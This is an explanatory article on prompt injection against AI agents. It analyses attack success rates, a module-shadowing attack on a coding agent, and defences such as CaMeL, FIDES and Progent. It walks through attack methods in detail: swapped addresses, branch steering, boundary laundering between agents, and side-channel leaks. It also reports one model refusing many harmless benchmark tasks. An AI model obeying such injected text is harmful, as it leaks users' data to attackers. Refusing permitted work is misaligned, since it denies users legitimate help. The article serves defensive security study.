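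More capable models aren't always more resistant to attack. In the browser without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most capable line, had an attack success rate of 29.7%, while Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.93%. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack. They think a developer's training methods matter more.

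Without reasoning, Opus 4.8's attack success rate rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

Some attacks may still work in the browser, even though none succeeded in the 129 scenarios tested. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still include none of those vulnerable scenarios about 5% of the time. The test also didn't measure how often other kinds of attack would succeed.

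Comparing success rates across system cards can also mislead. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a coding test, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. The newer Opus 4.8 failed in more than half of the coding scenarios in a later card. It may be worse at resisting attacks, but a harder test seems more likely, since Anthropic keeps replacing tests that its models consistently pass. Comparing models within the same card avoids this problem.

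### What more attempts achieve

An attacker who fails once can often try again, for example by sending another email. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A single attack attempt on Opus 4.5 succeeds 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The Decoder reports 33.6% for ten attempts, which is close to that prediction, but only 63.0% for 100.

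The gap makes sense if some scenarios are much harder to beat than others. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and work 7.5% of the time in the rest. The chance of success after $k$ attempts is then

$$0.63 \times \big(1-(1-0.075)^k\big)$$

This gives 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, almost exactly the reported figures. Other combinations would fit too, so the match doesn't prove that 37% of scenarios are safe. Attacks on some of those scenarios might succeed after a few thousand attempts.

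The computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme example of uneven success rates. About 15 of Shade's 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the others. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have reached about nine scenarios. The 0.54% average understates the risk to a user whose agent does the vulnerable task every day.

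Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern at much higher rates. According to VentureBeat, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with reasoning on. After 200 attempts, the reported rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every scenario had a 17.8% success rate per attempt and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed in each scenario. The reported percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in the later computer-use test, so every attempt probably failed in at least three scenarios even without safeguards.

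The formula also assumes that an attacker learns nothing from failure. An attacker who reads the agent's replies and revises the text may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. In the Arena, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For some models, the number of successes jumped when someone found a template that worked widely.

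### What a rate of 0.2% means across a million pages

Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile, and each hostile page has a 0.2% chance of successfully attacking an agent running Opus 5. An agent that reads 1,000 pages a day would meet a hostile page about every ten days, and an attack would succeed about once in 14 years, so few individual users would notice a problem. Across a million such agents, about 200 attacks would succeed every day.

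These invented numbers probably exaggerate the current danger, because the 0.2% comes from selected attacks by motivated people. Google's search of the web found mostly pranks and other simple injections. Product safeguards would stop some of the rest.

An attacker who prepares well could do much better than the average, because they can try hundreds of attacks in private and copy one that works onto many pages. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half succeeded again on the same model. For a criminal with a working attack, that rate is more relevant than the roughly 0.5% across all attempts. The attack would still have to suit what other users' agents were doing, and a developer who noticed it could block that text.

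### Is the problem nearly solved?

The results for Opus 5 changed some people's view of prompt injection. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later he published *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the zero successes in 129 scenarios with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. But the zero was for Opus 5 with auto mode, and the model alone failed in 11 of those scenarios.

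The best argument that training has nearly eliminated the vulnerability is that Opus 5 resisted, across several kinds of task, attacks that worked on its predecessor. Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, because the test attacker can practise on the scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system and risks detection with every attempt. That argument is less convincing for a widely sold coding agent, because a real attacker can practise on it too.

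Some of the tests were also easier than they sound. Shade's coding attacks were adaptive, but it had developed them on older models before Anthropic tried them on Opus 5. Earlier system cards included a bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly for rewards. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card, so the tests didn't include the kind of attacker who had beaten every scenario in the twelve-defence study.

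In August 2026, the security researcher wunderwuzzi tried an attack on Claude Code, a coding agent built on Opus 5. As described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), the researcher asked the agent to summarise a website, which led it to run the attacker's code. The attack used module shadowing, in which a Python program loads the wrong file because that file has the same name as a component the program needs. With auto mode on, the attack worked in 60 to 80% of a small number of runs.

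Anthropic had hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test the same model in auto mode. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported a success rate of 0.00%. Both results can be correct, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a set of attacks worked across many scenarios, while wunderwuzzi looked for one attack that worked and then measured how reliable it was. Wunderwuzzi's 60 to 80% is therefore a poor guide to how often a typical attack would succeed, but one reliable attack shows that the true rate isn't zero.

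PromptArmor, another security company, says the attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark have succeeded against the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark tests attacks on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor also says it is the only known benchmark whose attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from finding them, just as model developers benefit from low attack success rates.

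OpenAI's figures show how much a result can depend on who writes the attacks. In tests with GPT-Red, its trained attacking model, OpenAI measured a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives much higher rates for indirect attacks: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the Terra version and 2.94% for Luna. Luna was the most resistant of the three on these tests but the least resistant to the Gray Swan attacks, whose success rates for 15 attempts were 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

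Training has clearly made attacks written for other models much less likely to work. The evidence that it also stops a determined attacker who can practise on the product itself is much weaker, and wunderwuzzi's attack is evidence against it. Since mid-August, Claude Code has started by default in auto mode, which replaces a person's approval of each action with a classifier. Whether or not auto mode is on, wunderwuzzi advises users who worry about injections to run the agent in an isolated environment and monitor it.

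## Does it help to separate the model that reads from the model that plans?

Training and filters are both meant to keep an attacker's text from fooling the model. Another approach is to assume that any model that reads such text may obey it, and to make sure that model can't act.

### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed separating the two models seven months after naming prompt injection. The planner sees only trusted text and calls tools, while a quarantined reader processes untrusted content without access to tools. An ordinary software controller runs those calls and passes text to the reader.

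Suppose the user requests a summary of the supplier's email. The planner requests the newest email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and returns only that name to the planner. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into the reader's prompt, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and notifies the planner that it is ready. The planner then has the controller show `$VAR2` to the user. The request for the contract folder has reached the reader, and perhaps the user, but not the planner, which is the only model that could forward the folder.

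The design works only if the reader's free text never reaches the planner, because a compromised reader can repeat the attack in its output. Willison allows an exception when the reader has to pick from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent". The controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it on, so the planner may get a wrong answer but not an injected instruction.

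Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner ruins the protection. The planner also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker can try to persuade the user to paste in malicious text. The summary can also contain text that tricks the user, such as a request to copy a string of encoded private data into a website.

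### CaMeL and the document for Bob

In the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out another gap in the design and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) goes through their main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. If other people can edit the notes, the notes are untrusted content.

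CaMeL's planner sees only the user's request. From that, it writes a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. A simplified program for this task would be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
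```

The planner writes all five lines before anything opens the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and calls the tools and the reader. The program can require the reader to answer in a certain format, such as an email address.

The interpreter also attaches a provenance label to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, these labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Anything derived from a value inherits its label, so `address`, which comes from the untrusted notes, is untrusted too.

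Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the values passed to it and their labels, and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy could let the assistant send a file to people who already have permission to read it, but require the user's approval for anyone else.

Suppose an attacker edits the notes to include an instruction to forward all the user's contracts to an outside address. The reader may try to follow it, but it can only return a value for `name` or `address`. No line of the program searches for contracts, so nothing in the notes can make the assistant collect and forward them. Willison's original design would stop this attack too.

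Now suppose the attacker writes no instruction and only replaces Bob's address with their own. The program runs as planned, and the reader correctly copies the address it finds. In Willison's original design, the controller would then send the document to the attacker, because the planner can't see the address and nothing else checks it. The CaMeL paper identified this gap. In CaMeL, the interpreter checks the address against a policy. Because the owner of this address has no permission to read the document, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

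The attacker could also change the name of the document. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists an altered file name among the attacks that CaMeL's policies can block. If the new name belongs to a salary list that Bob may not read, the policy in this example denies the email, but if it belongs to a file he may read, he gets the wrong file. The policy checks who may receive the data, but it can't check whether the notes are accurate.

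Someone therefore has to write good policies and keep them up to date. The assistant may also have to question the user when the notes contain no attack, for instance if Bob has a new address that it doesn't recognise. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users who get many such questions may start approving everything. Willison still considered CaMeL the first credible defence that didn't just add more AI, but he was nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

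The split has a privacy benefit too. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could act as the reader. The company that runs the planner would then see the user's request but not their notes.

### What control-flow integrity guarantees

CaMeL stops the instruction about the contracts because it has control-flow integrity, a property that security engineers first defined for ordinary programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to agents. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that sets which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can follow only plans that depend solely on the user's request and other trusted information, such as its tool descriptions.

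In an ordinary agent, each action depends directly on everything the agent has read so far. With control-flow integrity, the planner $P$ first produces a plan $\pi$ from the request $p$ and the tool descriptions $d$, and the plan then determines each action $a_t$:

$$\pi \sim P(\cdot \mid p, d), \qquad a_t = \pi(r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}$ are the values that earlier steps returned. Untrusted content can change these values but not $\pi$. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, in a formal model of such agents, that an injection can't add a tool call but can make the reader's answer wrong, and that the plan will then use that answer.

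This guarantee treats the tool descriptions $d$ as trusted, so a malicious description can still influence the plan. It also allows untrusted content to determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. For example, a plan might pay an invoice today if the reader labels it overdue and schedule the payment otherwise. An attacker who gets the reader to label the invoice overdue can trigger payment today without violating control-flow integrity.

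*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how much protection comes from the plan alone. It examines 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a program for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the program already contained the actions the attacker needed. So when nearly all attacks in a test fail, the plan may have made only some of them impossible, and the rest may have failed for other reasons.

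The group ran CaMeL with two planner models. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished with the policies switched off, and in none of the 588 that finished with them on.

Two of the five successful attacks came from the group of 97, which the plan should have stopped. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner couldn't know what those instructions would be, so it wrote a program that would accept an instruction for any of the agent's tools, and the attacker's text could then choose the tools. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help if the plan is to follow whatever instructions the file contains. The same problem arises when a user gives an agent a to-do list to carry out.

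### The cost in tasks, tokens and time

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL's token use, which largely determines the price of running a model. With GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence.

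Later tests found larger drawbacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *AttriGuard* (2026), it raised the average time per task from 11.5 to 165.5 seconds with a Gemini model and from 14.2 to 105.4 seconds with a Llama model. *CapLite* (2026), which focuses on small models, reports that only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. Each paper presents a competing defence, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to its own setup, so the figures may overstate the drawbacks CaMeL would have in a system built around it.

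Garby and colleagues also have a competing system, but their test helps explain why CaMeL completes fewer tasks. Without policies, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs of the banking tasks with one model and 34 with the other. With policies, both numbers fell to 18. The 48 runs were only 16 tasks repeated three times, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But some of these tasks can't succeed under a strict policy, because they require the agent to use untrusted data in a sensitive action, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file.

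The group's own agent lets the planner approve specific uses of untrusted data before seeing any of it. The agent completed between 31 and 36 of the 48 runs, depending on the model. Only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong, both in a task where the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said. Approving a use in advance makes the task possible, but it also lets an attacker who can edit the file influence what the agent does.

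### What the labels miss

CaMeL's developers found that their system can leak secrets through side channels. A side channel reveals information indirectly, through some effect of a computation, such as how long it takes.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a program that repeats a harmless web request as many times as a secret number. None of the requests contains the number, so checking their contents against a policy would reveal nothing wrong. But whoever runs the website can count the requests and learn the secret. Errors and timing can leak information in similar ways, for instance if a program stops early only when an account is empty.

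CaMeL has a strict mode, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends switching on automatically when a secret determines how often a loop runs. The interpreter then blocks any call that would change something, or asks the user first. Developers can also limit the number of repetitions or combine the requests into one. Each of these measures can interfere with legitimate programs, since many ordinary tasks repeat an action for every item in a private list.

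Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak, which relies on code that never runs. In a version of their example, a program handles a secret bank balance:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(...)
```

Suppose the balance is above the threshold. The program sets `tmp` to false, and the interpreter labels `tmp` as secret because its value now depends on the balance. The next condition fails, so the line `rich = False` never runs and the interpreter never labels `rich` as secret. `rich` is still true and counts as public, so the policy allows the email. If the balance is below the threshold, `tmp` stays true, the program sets `rich` to false, and no email goes out. Anyone watching the inbox learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

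CaMeL can also leak information through retries. If a program fails, the planner writes a new one, and this retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and twenty such facts are enough to identify one number among about a million.

An attacker who can edit only the meeting notes can't write these programs, because the planner never sees the notes. The leak through `rich` would need a planner that happened to write code like this, or a user who pasted in a malicious request. However, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a leak that needs only an injection. Suppose a program chooses between two actions based on the reader's answer, and the labels don't record that the choice depended on that answer. The attacker can use the injection to tell the reader to answer "yes"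 only if the notes contain a certain secret. An outsider who sees which action the agent took then learns whether the notes contain that secret.

Careful engineering can close some of these gaps. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter and gave a computer-checked proof that secrets can't affect what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. The guarantee holds only if developers label the sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

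### Six ways to keep text away from decisions

CaMeL is one of the more elaborate designs of this kind, and many applications can use a simpler one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares six designs. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

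| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results | It can't use anything it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading | Change what goes into an action, such as the text of an email | It can't add a step after reading |
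| Map-reduce | A separate reader handles each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Mislead the reader about that one document | It can't do tasks that don't divide up by document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's output without seeing it | Falsify that output | The planner can't react to the text |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | Falsify values or influence which branch runs | The planner has to foresee every situation |
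| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion | The answer can't refer back to details of the prompt |

CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute, with labels and policies added. Unlike the rest, context minimisation protects against attacks in the user's own message. For instance, a car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database search, delete the message and then write a reply from the search results alone. A demand for a huge discount would no longer be in the model's input when it wrote the reply.

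The choice of pattern can matter even for a simple job, such as finding all tax documents on a computer and moving them to one folder. Under plan-then-execute, the agent might commit to using only a search command and a move command, but instructions in a malicious file could still cause it to search for sensitive documents and move them to a public drive. Map-reduce is safer here because a separate reader looks at each file and reports only whether it concerns tax. At worst, a malicious file is moved to the wrong place.

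Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for specific applications and combining several patterns.

### When the next step depends on the text

These patterns have few drawbacks when the user's request already determines the steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is true of most requests to an email assistant. If a user wants to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant can plan from the start to look up who they are and then write to them.

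An agent that answers questions from a database loses more from this separation. Normally, it would read the results of a query and write a better one if something was missing. If the planner can't see the results, it can't judge whether they answer the question.

Programming is harder still, because a programmer often reads an error message or a page of documentation to decide what to do next. In the safest design the group considers for a coding agent, a quarantined reader converts outside documentation into a strict list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. This conversion will probably remove an injection, but it also removes the documentation's explanations and examples.

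A planner that can't read the text has to anticipate every kind of situation the text might create. If each of ten steps has three possible outcomes, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ routes through the task. The planner doesn't need to list them all, since it can write a program that uses loops and reuses code for similar situations. Letting the planner read the text and change its plan would avoid the need to anticipate everything, but it gives up the guarantee that the text can't affect the plan.

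Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested how much an agent can plan in advance when it operates a computer through its screen. Their planner wrote a complete program without seeing the screen, including checks for likely situations such as a cookie notice on a website. On average, these programs contained 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo. About half of each program went unused in a given run.

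The split agent did better than one might expect from an agent that plans without seeing the screen, but it still solved far fewer tasks than an undefended one. Of the 109 tasks that an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the same model in the split design solved 28.4% on the first attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 56.9% at least once. Repeated attempts help only if something can recognise the successful one, and an agent can't safely make five attempts at sending an email or deleting a file. The split agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens. The choice of planner affected success more than the choice of the model that read the screen, so newer planners would probably do better.

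Those branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent. Foerster and colleagues placed an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice on a web page. The plan already had a branch for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement, which led to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker's content steers the agent into a branch that the planner wrote.

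Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues then built a benchmark for such attacks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026). Across 74 attack configurations, branch steering succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the split design. Control-flow integrity therefore gave almost no protection against attacks designed to stay within the plan. The group reduced the success rate to 0% by also fixing in advance which websites and values each branch could use, and the agent kept 97% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks. They designed both the benchmark and the defence, so outsiders may still find attacks that fit within those limits.

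### Three protected agents that fail together

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents, which an orchestrator calls much as it calls tools. Each agent treats the orchestrator's message as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied whether such a system is secure if every agent uses CaMeL.

In their example, a user asks for a Slack message to a colleague, Julie, summarizing all job applicants. The orchestrator can call a database agent and a notification agent, which can send Slack messages and emails. All three use CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as planner and reader. The database contains an attacker's instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

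The orchestrator's planner writes a program that gets the data from the database agent, has a reader summarise it, and has the notification agent send the summary to Julie. The database agent fetches the records without showing them to its planner. The orchestrator's reader then writes a summary that includes the attacker's instruction, and the orchestrator's planner doesn't see the summary either. Up to this point, both agents have acted as they would have without the attack.

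Then the orchestrator's program pastes the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner reads the attacker's instruction as trusted text. The planner writes a program with two actions, a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker. Each agent has followed its own rules, but text that one agent handled as data has reached another as a request. The group calls this boundary laundering.

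None of the agents in this test had security policies. A policy in the notification agent might have blocked the email to an unknown address. But if the message is sent without its labels, the policy can't detect that the applicants' data is private or that the address came from the database.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result about systems in which the agents form a tree, meaning that every agent except the orchestrator at the top has exactly one parent that can call it. Any such system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if every agent has it individually.

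The proof assumes that for any tool an agent has, some request will make the agent call it and return the result. It also assumes that for any two of the agent's tools, some request will make the agent call one and then pass the other an input that depends on the first tool's result. Other agents count as tools here.

Suppose agent $A$ has a tool that returns untrusted data. Since there are at least two agents, $A$ must have a child or a parent. If it has a child, some request makes $A$ call the tool and then send the child a message that depends on the result. If it has a parent, some request makes the parent call $A$, receive the untrusted data and then call $A$ again with a message that depends on that data. In both cases, a planner receives a request containing untrusted data.

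The result means only that at least one request makes the system vulnerable. Protecting the agents individually still stops many attacks. In one test, a public database contained an injection meant to make a database agent open a private database. When the agents used CaMeL, the attack failed in all five trials because the database agent's planner never read the injection.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into two parts. One is a message that the receiving planner can read, such as "send the supplied text to Julie on Slack". The other is a set of values, such as the summary, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps labels attached to values as they move between agents. The proof no longer has to assume that agents won't put what they have read into another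 agent's instructions, because multi-CaMeL prevents it.

The group tested the repair on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator divides the work among two to four agents. It ran 949 attacked tasks for each combination of model and defence, and also measured how many of 97 ordinary tasks the agents completed. Each cell in the table gives the figures for no CaMeL, CaMeL in each agent, and multi-CaMeL.

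| Model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 69.1%, 53.6%, 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 86.6%, 73.2%, 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1%, 0.5%, 0.0% | 78.4%, 38.1%, 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6%, 0.4%, 0.0% | 76.3%, 42.3%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 27.8%, 13.4%, 7.2% |

On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 12.9% comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both old models. Every attack that got past CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted a website's text, including an injection, into its message to the Slack agent, which then sent a third person a malicious link.

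The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence. Multi-CaMeL therefore had nothing to prevent on that model, and it lowered the share of completed tasks by about 21 percentage points. A developer might still accept that loss, because the protection doesn't depend on whether a model has learned to resist a particular attack. But the benchmark can't measure how many additional attacks multi-CaMeL would stop on a current model.

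The loss in task success also varied with the model and the kind of work. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Better planners therefore seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, but on MultiAgentDojo, switching from CaMeL to multi-CaMeL still lowered GPT-5.5's success by about 7 points.

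Most of the failed tasks needed a step that became clear only after an agent had seen some data. Others failed because one agent couldn't find exactly what another had asked for and supplied something similar, such as readings for a different period. The calling agent's planner had already written its program, so the program continued with the wrong data.

Multi-CaMeL also inherits some of CaMeL's weaknesses. If the interpreter misses a dependency, as in the example with the bank balance, it may let through a message that depends on untrusted data. The guarantee also covers only agents arranged in a tree. Agents that write to a shared memory, or message each other in both directions, would need a similar separation wherever one agent's output can become another's instructions.

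## Can checks on actions contain a model that has been fooled?

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner, but in an ordinary agent the same model reads that text and chooses the next action. Developers can still protect such an agent with an action check, which is code outside the model that uses fixed rules to allow or block each action the model proposes. An attacker who has fooled the model must still get a harmful action past this check.

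### Security rules from the 1970s

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces these checks to older work on computer security. In 1972 J. P. Anderson described a reference monitor, a check that every access to protected data has to pass. It should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles include least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

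Under Biba's 1977 integrity rules, a process that reads data less trustworthy than itself drops to the trust level of that data, and no process may change anything above its own level. Under the same rules, an AI agent that has read a stranger's email can no longer authorise actions that require trust, such as sending files.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send their manager a summary of the supplier's email. Each piece of data has one of two labels, trusted or untrusted, and the agent's context counts as trusted only if everything in it does. The agent makes three tool calls:

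| Tool call | Context before the call | Does the call change anything or send data out? | Decision | Context after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the manager's address in the company directory | Trusted | No | Allow | Trusted |
| Read the newest email | Trusted | No | Allow | Untrusted |
| Send an email | Untrusted | Yes | Block | Untrusted |

The check would stop a fooled agent from forwarding the contract folder, and it doesn't need to recognise the attack to do so. But it would also block the summary the user asked for. The main drawback of strict rules is that once an agent has read anything untrusted, it can do little except read more and answer its user, unless someone approves an exception.

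### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that reduces this drawback. Like Willison's two-model design, FIDES hides tool results from the planner in variables, but it hides only results that are less trusted than the context. The planner can then send the manager a quarantined reader's summary of the email without having read the email or the summary.

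FIDES labels each part of that last call separately. The decision to send an email and the manager's address come from a trusted context, and only the text is untrusted. A developer can therefore set the rule

$$\text{allow the email only if}\quad \ell_{\text{decision}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{recipient}} = \text{trusted}$$

Here $\ell$ is a label and $\sqcup$ combines two labels, giving "trusted" only if both are trusted. The rule ignores the label of the text, so the manager gets the summary, including anything the attacker put into it.

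FIDES, like CaMeL, also labels each piece of data with the people who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list, then only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. FIDES can block an email unless every recipient may read the data in it. This rule alone doesn't stop a fooled agent from sending unwanted emails, but it limits what those emails can reveal.

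When the planner needs information about a hidden text, FIDES also has the reader answer in a restricted format and records that format in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a developer may decide to let it influence an action.

FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when it had suitable policies. With the checks switched off, practical attacks worked on every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding the data wasn't enough by itself. Under the same checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

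The to-do list remains difficult because a planner has to read it to carry it out, and reading it makes the context untrusted. Labels also have to be right. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege without tracking labels. It keeps a list of the tool calls an agent may make for its current task, with conditions on their arguments, and blocks all others.

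In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. One task is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so Progent adds rules that allow the agent to read emails and post to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent restricts posts to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails.

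A language model writes these rules and updates them as the agent works, which means an attacker's text could fool it too. Progent therefore compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the change is a narrowing when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, checks this condition. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow permissions, but any change that adds permissions needs approval.

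Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. In that test, however, the approver accepted every new permission, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check couldn't contain a fooled model. The 1.0% therefore mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every added permission, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates needed approval.

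### What these benchmark scores are worth

A very low attack success rate on AgentDojo doesn't prove much, because a simple filter can achieve one too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* tested a filter that uses a language model to rewrite each tool result and remove suspicious content. None of AgentDojo's standard attacks got past the filter. The researchers then tried more deceptive templates on the benchmark's Slack tasks and let an attacking model revise its text over ten rounds, which raised the total success rate to 30.0%.

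The paper also reports flaws in how AgentDojo measures usefulness. Some injections overwrite information the agent needs, such as the items on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. One Slack task counts as failed if the recipient gets more than one new message. After the researchers fixed such problems, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

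Agent Security Bench, on which Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, has a more serious flaw. It adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose it, then counts any call to that tool as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25% without any defence. Much of Progent's apparent benefit on this benchmark therefore comes from the way the test works.

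### Attackers who adapt to the check

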